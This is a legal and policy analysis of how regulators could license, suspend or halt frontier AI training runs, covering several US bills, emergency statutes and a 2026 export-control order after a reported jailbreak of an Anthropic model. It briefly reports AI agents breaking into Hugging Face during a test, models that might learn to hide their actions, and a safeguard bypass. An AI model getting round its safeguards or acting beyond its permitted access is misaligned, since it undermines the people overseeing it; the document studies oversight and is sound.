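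The regulator also needs a way to check those reports. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, calls for the new agency to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would include training. ControlAI would add a separate compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities, which would give the regulator a source of information other than the developer.

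The compute licence would cover sites with as few as about a hundred H100s, which together can perform 10^17 operations a second. This low limit would make it hard to hide a large training run by splitting it across smaller sites. To replace a site with 100,000 H100s, a developer would need about a thousand sites just below the limit, and would have to make them work together. However, the regulator would also have to supervise many data centres that no frontier developer uses.

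Jayapal would bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. She wants to keep chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, but the rule could also make a halt easier to enforce. The regulator could order both the developer and the separate company that owns the chips to stop the training run.

All three proposals provide for shutting systems down. Jayapal would require companies to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. ControlAI would require licence applications to include shutdown procedures. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A shutdown duty does not depend on licensing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate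 House bill, would require large developers to keep the technical means to shut a model down, according to the office of Representative Ted Lieu.

Stopping a training run differs from stopping a model that serves customers. Engineers save a checkpoint and end the job on every machine. They must also make sure that no automated process restarts it and that nobody continues from a copy elsewhere. A licence should require the company to practise this with an inspector watching, ideally before the run is large enough to worry about. The drill would show how long a safe stop takes, so the regulator could set a realistic deadline, like the 48 hours the NRC gave the owner of the Surry reactors.

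### When the regulator could suspend permission

ControlAI's proposal has two versions, one for the United States and one for governments generally. In the general version, a regulator could take away a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and even pursue criminal charges, but only if the developer broke certain prohibitions. Both versions also give a board the power to order shutdowns. The American version limits this power to "dangerous" models or applications, which could prevent the board from stopping a developer whose own run looks safe. The general version has no such limit.

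The prohibitions are very broad. One bars AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Developers already use AI models to write code for new ones, so a strict reading could put every frontier laboratory in breach. The regulator could then halt the whole industry by acting against each company for cause. This would solve the problem of the faultless licensee, but only by leaving companies no way to keep working within the law. A court might well read the prohibition more narrowly.

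Under the Sanders-Casar bill, Congress would order an immediate pause on developing advanced AI, which would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. A company in the middle of a training run would have to stop even if it had done nothing wrong, and it would have no individual case to argue because the pause would apply to everyone. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI and could lose their authorisation if they broke the rules.

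It is less clear that the department could pause everyone a second time. The sponsors' summary describes a single pause that ends when the new system is ready, followed by powers over particular dangerous systems. The bill's ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" might provide another route. According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive humans and the capacity of a system to modify its own functions. If tests showed that most frontier models had one of these characteristics, the department might be able to stop most frontier runs, although it would have to establish this for each model.

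The permanent ban on superintelligence is a weaker basis for an early halt. In the sponsors' summary of 3 September, the ban covered a system that could match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The definition in the bill as introduced requires a system to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate. A separate part of the definition covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. A regulator would struggle to prove that a model six weeks into training already met either part.

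Jayapal's framework is the least specific about training. Inspectors could trigger an emergency shutdown, but the framework does not set out what would justify one or whether it would cover a model still in training. If only Congress can grant charters to the largest developers, only Congress may be able to suspend them, and passing a law could easily take longer than the six weeks left in the run. A final bill would need to give the Charter Authority explicit power to suspend those charters.

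| Proposal | Who needs permission | Could the regulator suspend a run under way? | Could it suspend every run at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Developers aiming to train above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, after a violation, or if the board finds the model dangerous | No express power in the American version |
| Sanders-Casar | Companies that build or sell advanced AI (10^25 operations or more) | Yes, through the initial pause; later, if a company breaks the rules or a system is dangerous | Congress would do so at the start; the summary describes no power to repeat it |
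| Jayapal | "AI companies", with approval from Congress for those worth $1 billion or more | Possibly, through the emergency shutdown | No express power |

Appeals get the least attention. None of ControlAI's proposal, the sponsors' summary of the Sanders-Casar bill, or the published account of Jayapal's framework describes an appeals process. If a final law also left it out, the Administrative Procedure Act would supply much of what was missing, through its rules on warning a licence holder before a suspension and on court review.

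It would be better to write the timetable into the licensing law. Under the NRC's procedure, a challenge to an order's immediate effect takes roughly three weeks once the owner files it, which is half the time that remained in the Monday run. A suspension should also preserve the latest checkpoint under seal until the appeal is over. If the regulator could delete the model at once, as ControlAI's general version might allow, a developer that later won its case would get nothing back.

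### How far the comparison with reactors holds

The comparison with nuclear reactors works best for the buildings, because the largest data centres are also few and hard to hide. A regulator could station an inspector at each data centre that can train a frontier model, as the NRC planned to do at reactors, if it could recruit enough people who understand the work.

Activity inside those buildings is harder to observe. An inspector can confirm that a reactor has shut down by checking its temperature, but a data centre that has stopped training may stay just as busy serving customers, because the same chips do both jobs. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving, since much of the computing goes into running the model on practice tasks. An inspector would need to see records of what each group of chips was doing, because electricity use alone would prove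 very little.

A developer can also move a training run by copying a checkpoint to any site with enough chips, including one abroad, whereas the owners of the five reactors that the NRC closed in 1979 could not carry on in another state. A single run can be spread across several data centres, and Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way. Licences for data centres reduce this problem within the United States. To cover training abroad, the law would have to bind American developers wherever they work, and foreign developers would still be outside the licensing regime.

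The lack of a safety standard is a more serious weakness. In 1979 the NRC could compare the stress in a pipe with the limit in a published code, so owners knew what to fix. No regulator has an agreed limit for how deceptive a model may be or how well it may write attack code. A licensing agency could begin with rough standards and improve them, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest regulators might learn to do. Until those standards improved, its orders would depend heavily on the judgement of experts who disagree.

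A model can also become dangerous earlier in its development than a reactor can. The NRC traditionally issued a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it, much like the two approvals in Salvador's scheme. A half-built reactor contains no fuel and can't melt down, but a half-trained model can already write code and use tools if the developer lets it. Training therefore needs closer supervision than reactor construction does.

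A model can still be dangerous after it has finished training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and suspending the company's training licence would not by itself have stopped it from running them. The law would also need to cover internal use, because approval before public release, which all three proposals would require in some form, comes too late to prevent such incidents.

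The 1979 shutdowns, which all stemmed from one faulty program, suggest how a regulator could stop several companies on common technical grounds. Frontier developers use similar training methods, and researchers might discover that one of these teaches models to hide what they are doing. The regulator could then suspend every run that used it and let each company restart after replacing the method. This is probably the strongest case for a broad suspension, but it depends on a discovery that researchers may not make in time.

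### The clause for a company that has done nothing wrong

On the Monday there is no such discovery. The company has met every condition of its licence, its checkpoints have passed their tests, and the government wants all frontier training to stop anyway. To allow that, the licensing law would need a clause along these lines:

> The regulator may suspend any training licence, or all licences of a class, with immediate effect if it finds that continued training could seriously endanger public safety, or that suspension is necessary to carry out an international agreement. It may do so even if the holder has broken no rule.

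The words "all licences of a class" let the regulator consider frontier training as a whole. Without them, the company could argue that the regulator must find a danger in its particular run, and good test results would support its case. The last sentence of the clause prevents any careful developer from arguing that it is entitled to keep its licence because it has followed the rules.

A halt under an international agreement needs its own legal ground because the danger may come from the race between developers, even if no single training run is unsafe. A safety regulator may have no authority to consider that danger. The NRC's lawyers doubted that it could weigh the country's need for electricity, and a court could similarly decide that an AI safety agency has no authority to carry out foreign policy.

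Congress could also make every licence require the developer to stop training within, say, 48 hours if the regulator published a general notice. The developer would then know about the risk before it spent money on the run, and could plan for a safe stop. Its investors would know too, and might demand a higher return.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while a timely application for renewal is pending. Even if licences were very short, a company that applied on time could therefore keep training until the agency decided. Congress could exempt training licences from that rule, or require new permission at fixed stages, such as between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A staged licence would let the regulator refuse permission for the next stage, but it would not help the regulator halt training immediately if that stage was still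 a month away.

The clause also needs an end date or a test for restarting, because a faultless AI company, unlike the reactor owners, has nothing to repair. The length of the Sanders-Casar pause would depend on how quickly the government hired staff and wrote rules, which the companies could not control. Alternatively, a suspension could lapse after 90 days unless the regulator published new findings and renewed it. That would give the company a date to plan around and require the regulator to keep looking for evidence, although 90 days is about as long as the training run was meant to take.

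## Which emergency powers could stop a training run, and how far do they reach?

Congress has passed no such clause, so a President who wanted to stop the Monday run this year would have to rely on existing laws. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, surveyed those laws in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It found the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) among the most promising, and thought the government was unlikely to use section 606(c) of the Communications Act.

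President Trump has since revoked the 2023 executive order that applied the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to AI. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he had based on IEEPA, and his defence secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. In June officials used export controls, which do not depend on an emergency, to take two models offline.

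Stopping a training run for a few weeks is a smaller task than licensing an industry, but it requires a clear power to forbid an activity, and few of these laws contain one.

### Declaring the emergency

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a President declares a national emergency by signing a proclamation or order, publishing it and sending it to Congress. He must also name the statutes whose powers he means to use. The Act does not define an emergency, so he has wide freedom to decide that frontier training is one, and he could complete the paperwork in a day.

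An emergency declaration lasts a year, and the President can renew it by publishing a notice. Congress can end it sooner by passing a joint resolution, which the President can veto. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* lists 19 yearly notices, from 2004 to 2022, that continued a single emergency concerning Zimbabwe. Time limits would therefore not prevent a six-week halt.

A declaration makes more than a hundred statutory powers available, but few relate to computing. IEEPA and section 606(c) come closest.

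### The foreign link in IEEPA

Section 1701 of IEEPA, in the U.S. Code (2000), lets the President respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The President must declare a new emergency for each new threat rather than rely on an old one, according to the text published by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office.

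Whether AI training meets this test depends on what the government fears. If it fears that a foreign state is about to steal the model's weights, the threat plainly comes from abroad, although the company could reply that the remedy is better security. If it fears that the model will escape its developer's control, the threat comes from inside the United States. If it fears the race between American and foreign developers, it can argue that the foreign developers are a substantial source of the threat.

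The powers themselves are much closer to what a halt requires. The President may "prevent or prohibit" the use of property, which includes running a training job on chips, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in that property.

The government would therefore have to find out who paid for the data centre. If a Japanese bank had lent money against the chips, it would have an interest in them, and the government could plausibly forbid their use. A foreign fund's 5 per cent stake in the developer would be a weaker basis for acting, because a shareholder owns part of the company, not its machines. Under most sanctions programmes, the Treasury extends a freeze to a company only when sanctioned people own at least half of it. The statute itself sets no such threshold, so the government could argue for a broader reading. In 2002 a federal appeals court accepted a broad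 reading when it let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity that raised money for people abroad.

The order is an awkward basis for a general halt because, even on a broad reading, it might stop one developer and miss another whose money and equipment were entirely American. A developer could also try to escape the order by paying off its foreign lender.

IEEPA also has an exception that bars the President from using it to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. The exception probably wouldn't protect a training run inside one building, which imports and exports nothing. It matters more if the company responds to a halt by sending its latest checkpoint to a data centre abroad. According to the memorandum, it is uncertain whether the exception covers model weights. If it does, the government would need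 export controls to keep the checkpoint in the country.

Where IEEPA does apply, it is a strong tool. Civil fines can reach the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the prohibited transaction, and wilful violators can go to prison. The government may show a judge classified evidence without showing it to the company. A business that obeys an order in good faith is protected from lawsuits for doing so, so a cloud provider could cut off a developer without risking a claim for breach of contract. The President must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", report immediately on his actions, and report again at least every six months, but he doesn't need its approval.

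IEEPA's authority over AI training is clearest when foreign customers are involved, as the main attempt to apply it shows. The 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, relying on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule requiring providers to report transactions in which a foreign customer could produce a powerful model suited to cyberattacks. The rule would have covered a foreign company renting chips in Texas, but not an American company using its own.

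### A law for getting things made

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, but the Act requires neither a declared emergency nor a foreign threat. Title I lets the government give orders to companies, and the President need only consider an order necessary or appropriate "to promote the national defense". Congress has repeatedly widened the meaning of that phrase. According to the memorandum, official guidance applies Title I to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, so the President could probably apply it to a dangerous training run.

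Title I of the Defense Production Act contains two main powers. The priorities power lets the government make a company accept a contract and perform it ahead of its other work. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly puts its own orders first in defence purchasing, including for software. The allocations power lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War.

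Neither power includes a general right to forbid an activity, but an allocation can have that effect. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines it considered non-essential, under an earlier war law with very similar wording, because it wanted the miners and machinery for copper and other metals. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the present Act to stop exporters from sending certain masks and gloves abroad without its approval. In both cases the government wanted the resources for something else, whereas on the Monday it has no other use for the chips and only wants the training to stop.

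Nearly all recent uses of the Defense Production Act have aimed to increase production. In 2026 President Trump invoked it to raise munitions output (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*), and in October his administration turned to the Act's funds to increase fuel refining (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties have used the law to subsidise favoured industries under an increasingly broad idea of national defence. His criticism suggests that politicians can interpret the Act's purposes very broadly, but subsidies are a poor precedent for a ban on training.

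The memorandum describes two ways officials might use Title I to restrict training. They could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet certain conditions, or order a developer to put other work ahead of frontier training.

The first method would affect the next run more than this one, because the Monday company already has its chips. The Act also requires the President to make two findings before the government can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that he can't meet defence needs any other way without causing significant disruption and hardship.

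The second method would occupy the chips with government work. The Commerce Department could give a government computing job the highest priority rating, DX, and make it large enough to fill the whole data centre. The company would have to run that job before its own training. If an hour on one chip cost $2, filling 100,000 chips for the remaining six weeks would cost about $200 million, and the government would have to do the same at every other frontier developer. The government would also need a real job to run, or the company could fairly call the order a pretext. Under the department's regulations, a supplier may normally refuse a rated order for a service it doesn't perform, so a developer that has never rented out its training cluster would have a good argument for refusing.

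A wilful breach of Title I carries modest penalties: a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A large developer could easily pay the fine, but its executives might take the prison term more seriously.

One of the Act's lapsed titles let the President requisition property. The government's lawyers dismissed that power as too cumbersome in the 1952 steel case, and a President could not use it to take over a data centre today because it has expired.

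### From reporting to compulsion

The 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to learn about training runs, not to stop them. It relied mainly on section 705, which lets the government collect information from companies. Developers of powerful models had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. The Commerce Department said that, by 29 January 2024, it had begun requiring these reports.

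Even this reporting duty was unusual. The department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Critics objected that the Act was meant to support production, not restrict it. The memorandum described that argument as legally dubious. It was weak against a reporting duty, which left companies free to train, but would be much stronger against a halt. When President Trump revoked the order, the government lost a source of information that would help it decide which runs to stop, although a President could use section 705 to ask for the information again.

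On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which would have been a far more coercive use of the Act than requiring the 2023 reports.

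Hegseth wanted more from Anthropic's model, so his threat is only indirect evidence about a halt, but the legal dispute is still relevant. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was only changing the terms for an existing product. Making Anthropic retrain the model would mean demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that if Congress meant to grant such a power, it should have said so plainly.

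An order to halt training fits the Act's text even less well, because it demands no product. The Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology, which might help officials who wanted Anthropic to build something but gives little support for ordering a company to stop. The government could still rely on the very broad wording of the allocations power, which Rozenshtein thinks arguably favoured it in the dispute over contract terms. But presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to decide how far it extends.

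### Agreements to pause, and an Act that keeps expiring

Section 708 is the part of the Act that best suits a pause, but it cannot force anyone to join one. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that follow them gain a defence against antitrust suits. The memorandum suggests that frontier developers could use this to agree on a pause, or on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. Without such protection, rivals who agreed to hold back their products might fear prosecution as a cartel. The 2026 munitions memo invoked the same section, so officials are familiar with it. On the Monday, it would help with companies willing to stop if their competitors did, but the company in the example wants to continue.

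Title I of the Defense Production Act is temporary, while Section 708 is permanent. Congress has renewed the Act's temporary provisions at least 53 times and let them lapse twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Congress renewed the Act beyond September 2026, but only briefly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap funding bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities it extended. In late October, The Legal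 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) still gave 11 December as the date when government funding and several major authorisations would run out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representative Warren Davidson and colleagues introduced in March, could renew the Act for longer.

If the President issued the order on Monday 7 December 2026, Title I would be due to expire four days later, with six weeks of the training run left. Unless Congress extended the Act again, the company could argue from that weekend that nothing required it to keep its chips idle.

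### Radio stations, wires and data centres

Unlike the other American statutes, section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President a power to close things. Subsection (c), in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, lets him close any radio station once he has proclaimed a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. He may then also close any device that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

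AI chips run at one or two billion cycles a second and give off weak radiation within that range, so they arguably fit the first half of the description. But they don't fit the second half, because a pilot could not navigate by their signals. Congress added this wording in 1951 to stop an enemy from navigating by American signals. The memorandum suggests that the power might cover computers running AI systems that can help with navigation. A court would probably find that reading strained, because it treats the software, rather than the signal, as the navigational aid.

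The memorandum also says subsection (c) has never been used. That is true for computers, but the U.S. Code records an order on the use and control of radio stations that President Roosevelt issued three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The government's plans are still written for that kind of emergency. Rules in the Code of Federal Regulations provide for closing international broadcasting stations and controlling frequencies in areas of combat.

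Subsection (d) covers wire communication and fits a data centre somewhat better. The President may close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment. He must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States, so an AI emergency in peacetime would not be enough. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does.

A data centre's connections to the outside world are plausibly facilities for wire communication. Closing them would cut off customers and break up a run spread across several sites. A run inside one building could continue, because the chips need no outside connection to train. The government could argue that the cables between the chips are also communication facilities, but that reading would also cover almost any modern office.

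Under fines set decades ago, a company that wilfully disobeys faces up to $5,000, and an individual faces up to $1,000 and a year in prison. The maximum rises to $20,000 and 20 years only for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. If the government took control of a station or facility instead of closing it, it would have to compensate the owner.

### A statute written for any emergency

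Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 avoids most of these wording problems. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life, damage to property, and disruption of energy supplies or communications. The danger may come from inside or outside the country.

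In such an emergency, the King in Council may make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. A senior minister may make them if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations may prohibit "specified activities", which could include training a frontier model. To stop a training run, ministers would not need to find a foreign lender, create a government computing job, or classify a data centre as a radio station.

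The Act limits these powers through conditions and short deadlines. An emergency must have occurred, be under way or be about to occur, and the regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate to the danger. Ministers must also conclude that existing law may be too slow or too weak, so a licensing regime that worked well could make the emergency powers unavailable. The regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days even if approved. Ministers can make new ones, and would have to do so once to cover a run with six weeks left.

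Someone who breaks the regulations faces at most three months in prison. British governments have never used this part of the Act. During the coronavirus pandemic, they relied on public health law and a new statute instead.

A law of this kind would settle what a government may forbid, but not when it may do so. The Monday run has passed its tests and the model is only half trained, so ministers would find it hard to argue that a disaster was "about to occur". If they wanted the halt to carry out an international agreement, there might be no emergency at all. An American version would cover the training run more easily than any of the existing statutes, but the President would still need evidence of imminent danger.

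The table applies each law to the Monday run, and assumes for the British Act that the data centre is in the United Kingdom.

| Law | Could the government make the required finding? | Does the wording cover the run? | How long could the order last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Yes | No, it only opens other statutes | One year, renewable |
| IEEPA | Perhaps, if much of the threat comes from abroad | Only if foreigners have an interest in the chips or other property used | As long as the emergency |
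| Defense Production Act, Title I | Probably | Doubtful, because it can redirect work but has no general power to forbid it | Until the Act expires, at present 11 December 2026 |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Yes | Almost certainly not | No fixed limit |
| Communications Act, section 606(d) | Only in a war or threat of war | Perhaps the outside connections, but probably not the chips | Until six months after the war or threat ends |
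| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK) | Only if a disaster is close | Yes | 30 days, renewable |

### Why a government might use these laws anyway

On the Monday, the American statutes would have a great advantage over a licensing regime because they are already law. A President who learned over the weekend of a serious danger could declare an emergency and sign an IEEPA order the same day, without a hearing. He would not need a new agency, because the Treasury already writes and enforces such orders, and banks, chip suppliers and cloud companies have staff whose job is to comply with them. The run would be over in six weeks, whereas Congress might take years to pass a licensing law and the new regulator might take years more to hire its experts.

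An order to stop training might work even if its legal basis were weak. Rozenshtein expected that if Hegseth carried out his threat, Anthropic would probably comply under protest because of the criminal penalties and ask a court for a temporary restraining order within days. A company ordered to stop training would face the same choice. Some companies might stop at the mere prospect of an order, as Yankee Rowe's owner did. This pressure is weaker when a company's lawyers are confident of winning, and the lawyers for an all-American developer with no foreign lenders would have reason to be.

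Doing without a new agency also has a drawback, because existing staff would have to confirm that the training has stopped. IEEPA would help, since it lets the President demand records under oath for transactions within its scope. But the Treasury's sanctions staff are experts in tracing money, and they would have to learn over that same weekend how to tell a training run from ordinary use.

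## What happened when export controls took two models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, the closest the US government has come to ordering a halt to AI training. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. The department had declared no emergency and held no hearing. It lifted the controls 18 days later, before any court had decided whether they were lawful. The order only blocked deployment, so Anthropic could continue training.

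### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend their systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

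On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had got around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

Officials spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times on Friday. At 5:21 pm Eastern time the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person". The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened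 criminal and civil penalties. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

Lutnick's letter did not restrict American users, but Anthropic could not tell who they were. In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco counts as one. A customer's internet address shows their rough location but not their nationality. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It might have built such a check in a few weeks, but it had only 90 minutes, so it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

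### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass was not minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon. He also denied any link with the Pentagon's earlier decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

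Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, described a much smaller problem. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the technique had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

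Anthropic later tested this claim and reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but its tests are specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing comparable.

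The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. White House officials told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Nolan's source said nobody had previously told Anthropic of a national security threat. Both accounts could be roughly true if the requests and the order all came on the Friday. According to Reuters' source, the administration first contacted the company that day.

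Officials may also have been worried about China. Semafor reported that they suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks about Fable. Officials may have had a separate reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had no consumer guardrails to bypass. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports American concern that Anthropic had given the model to partners too closely linked to China.

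At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but nobody outside the government can tell whether its experts thought this one was dangerous.

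Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* why the disagreement is hard to resolve. Anthropic assumes in its defence that a government should control a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do. A government could instead act whenever a model has a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. That approach is easier to administer and guards against acting too late, since nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But it could cover nearly every frontier model. The department has not published a standard showing which approach it took.

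### How one letter can create a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law on exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally a company checks a public list to see whether its product needs a licence for a given country. Model weights are not on that list. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have added them, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

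The bureau can bypass the list by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which says, usually in private, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. It can skip the usual rulemaking, so the requirement can start at once, as it did for Nvidia's chips in 2022. Officials have used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, typically naming the customers that worry them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

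Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the letter. One was 15 CFR 744.22, which lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He did not explain which military intelligence uses he meant, or why a rule about those countries justified a ban on Canadians. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, so an order limited to users in China would have been easy to evade.

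The other was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power. Four members of Congress later pointed out that the same section requires public notice and consultation between departments before the government identifies such a technology. Kessler said no interagency review had taken place, and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

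Lutnick also relied on the "deemed export" rule in 15 CFR 734.13 to cover people inside the United States. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Austin who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague there has exported it to India under the rule.

### Is using a model an export?

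The deemed export rule requires a "release", but a Fable 5 customer receives only answers to prompts sent over the internet to Anthropic's servers. The weights stay on those servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers whether the controlled export could be the weights, the answers or access to the running model.

The weights fit most easily under export control law because they are the technology itself. But controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak, and would not affect ordinary customers.

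Some answers might also count as controlled technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Those items can include tools for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking the rest only if Anthropic's filters could not separate them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers.

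The department's case looks weakest on access, which is what the order cut off in practice. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover.

The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has repeatedly accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, selling answers starts to resemble handing over the model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters with an analogy to software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The distillation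 argument is also much stronger against a laboratory that sends millions of carefully chosen prompts than against a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to fill this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the Export Control Reform Act to foreigners who use controlled items over a network, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in the cloud because they cannot buy them. Before restricting remote access to an item, the government would have to find that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains.

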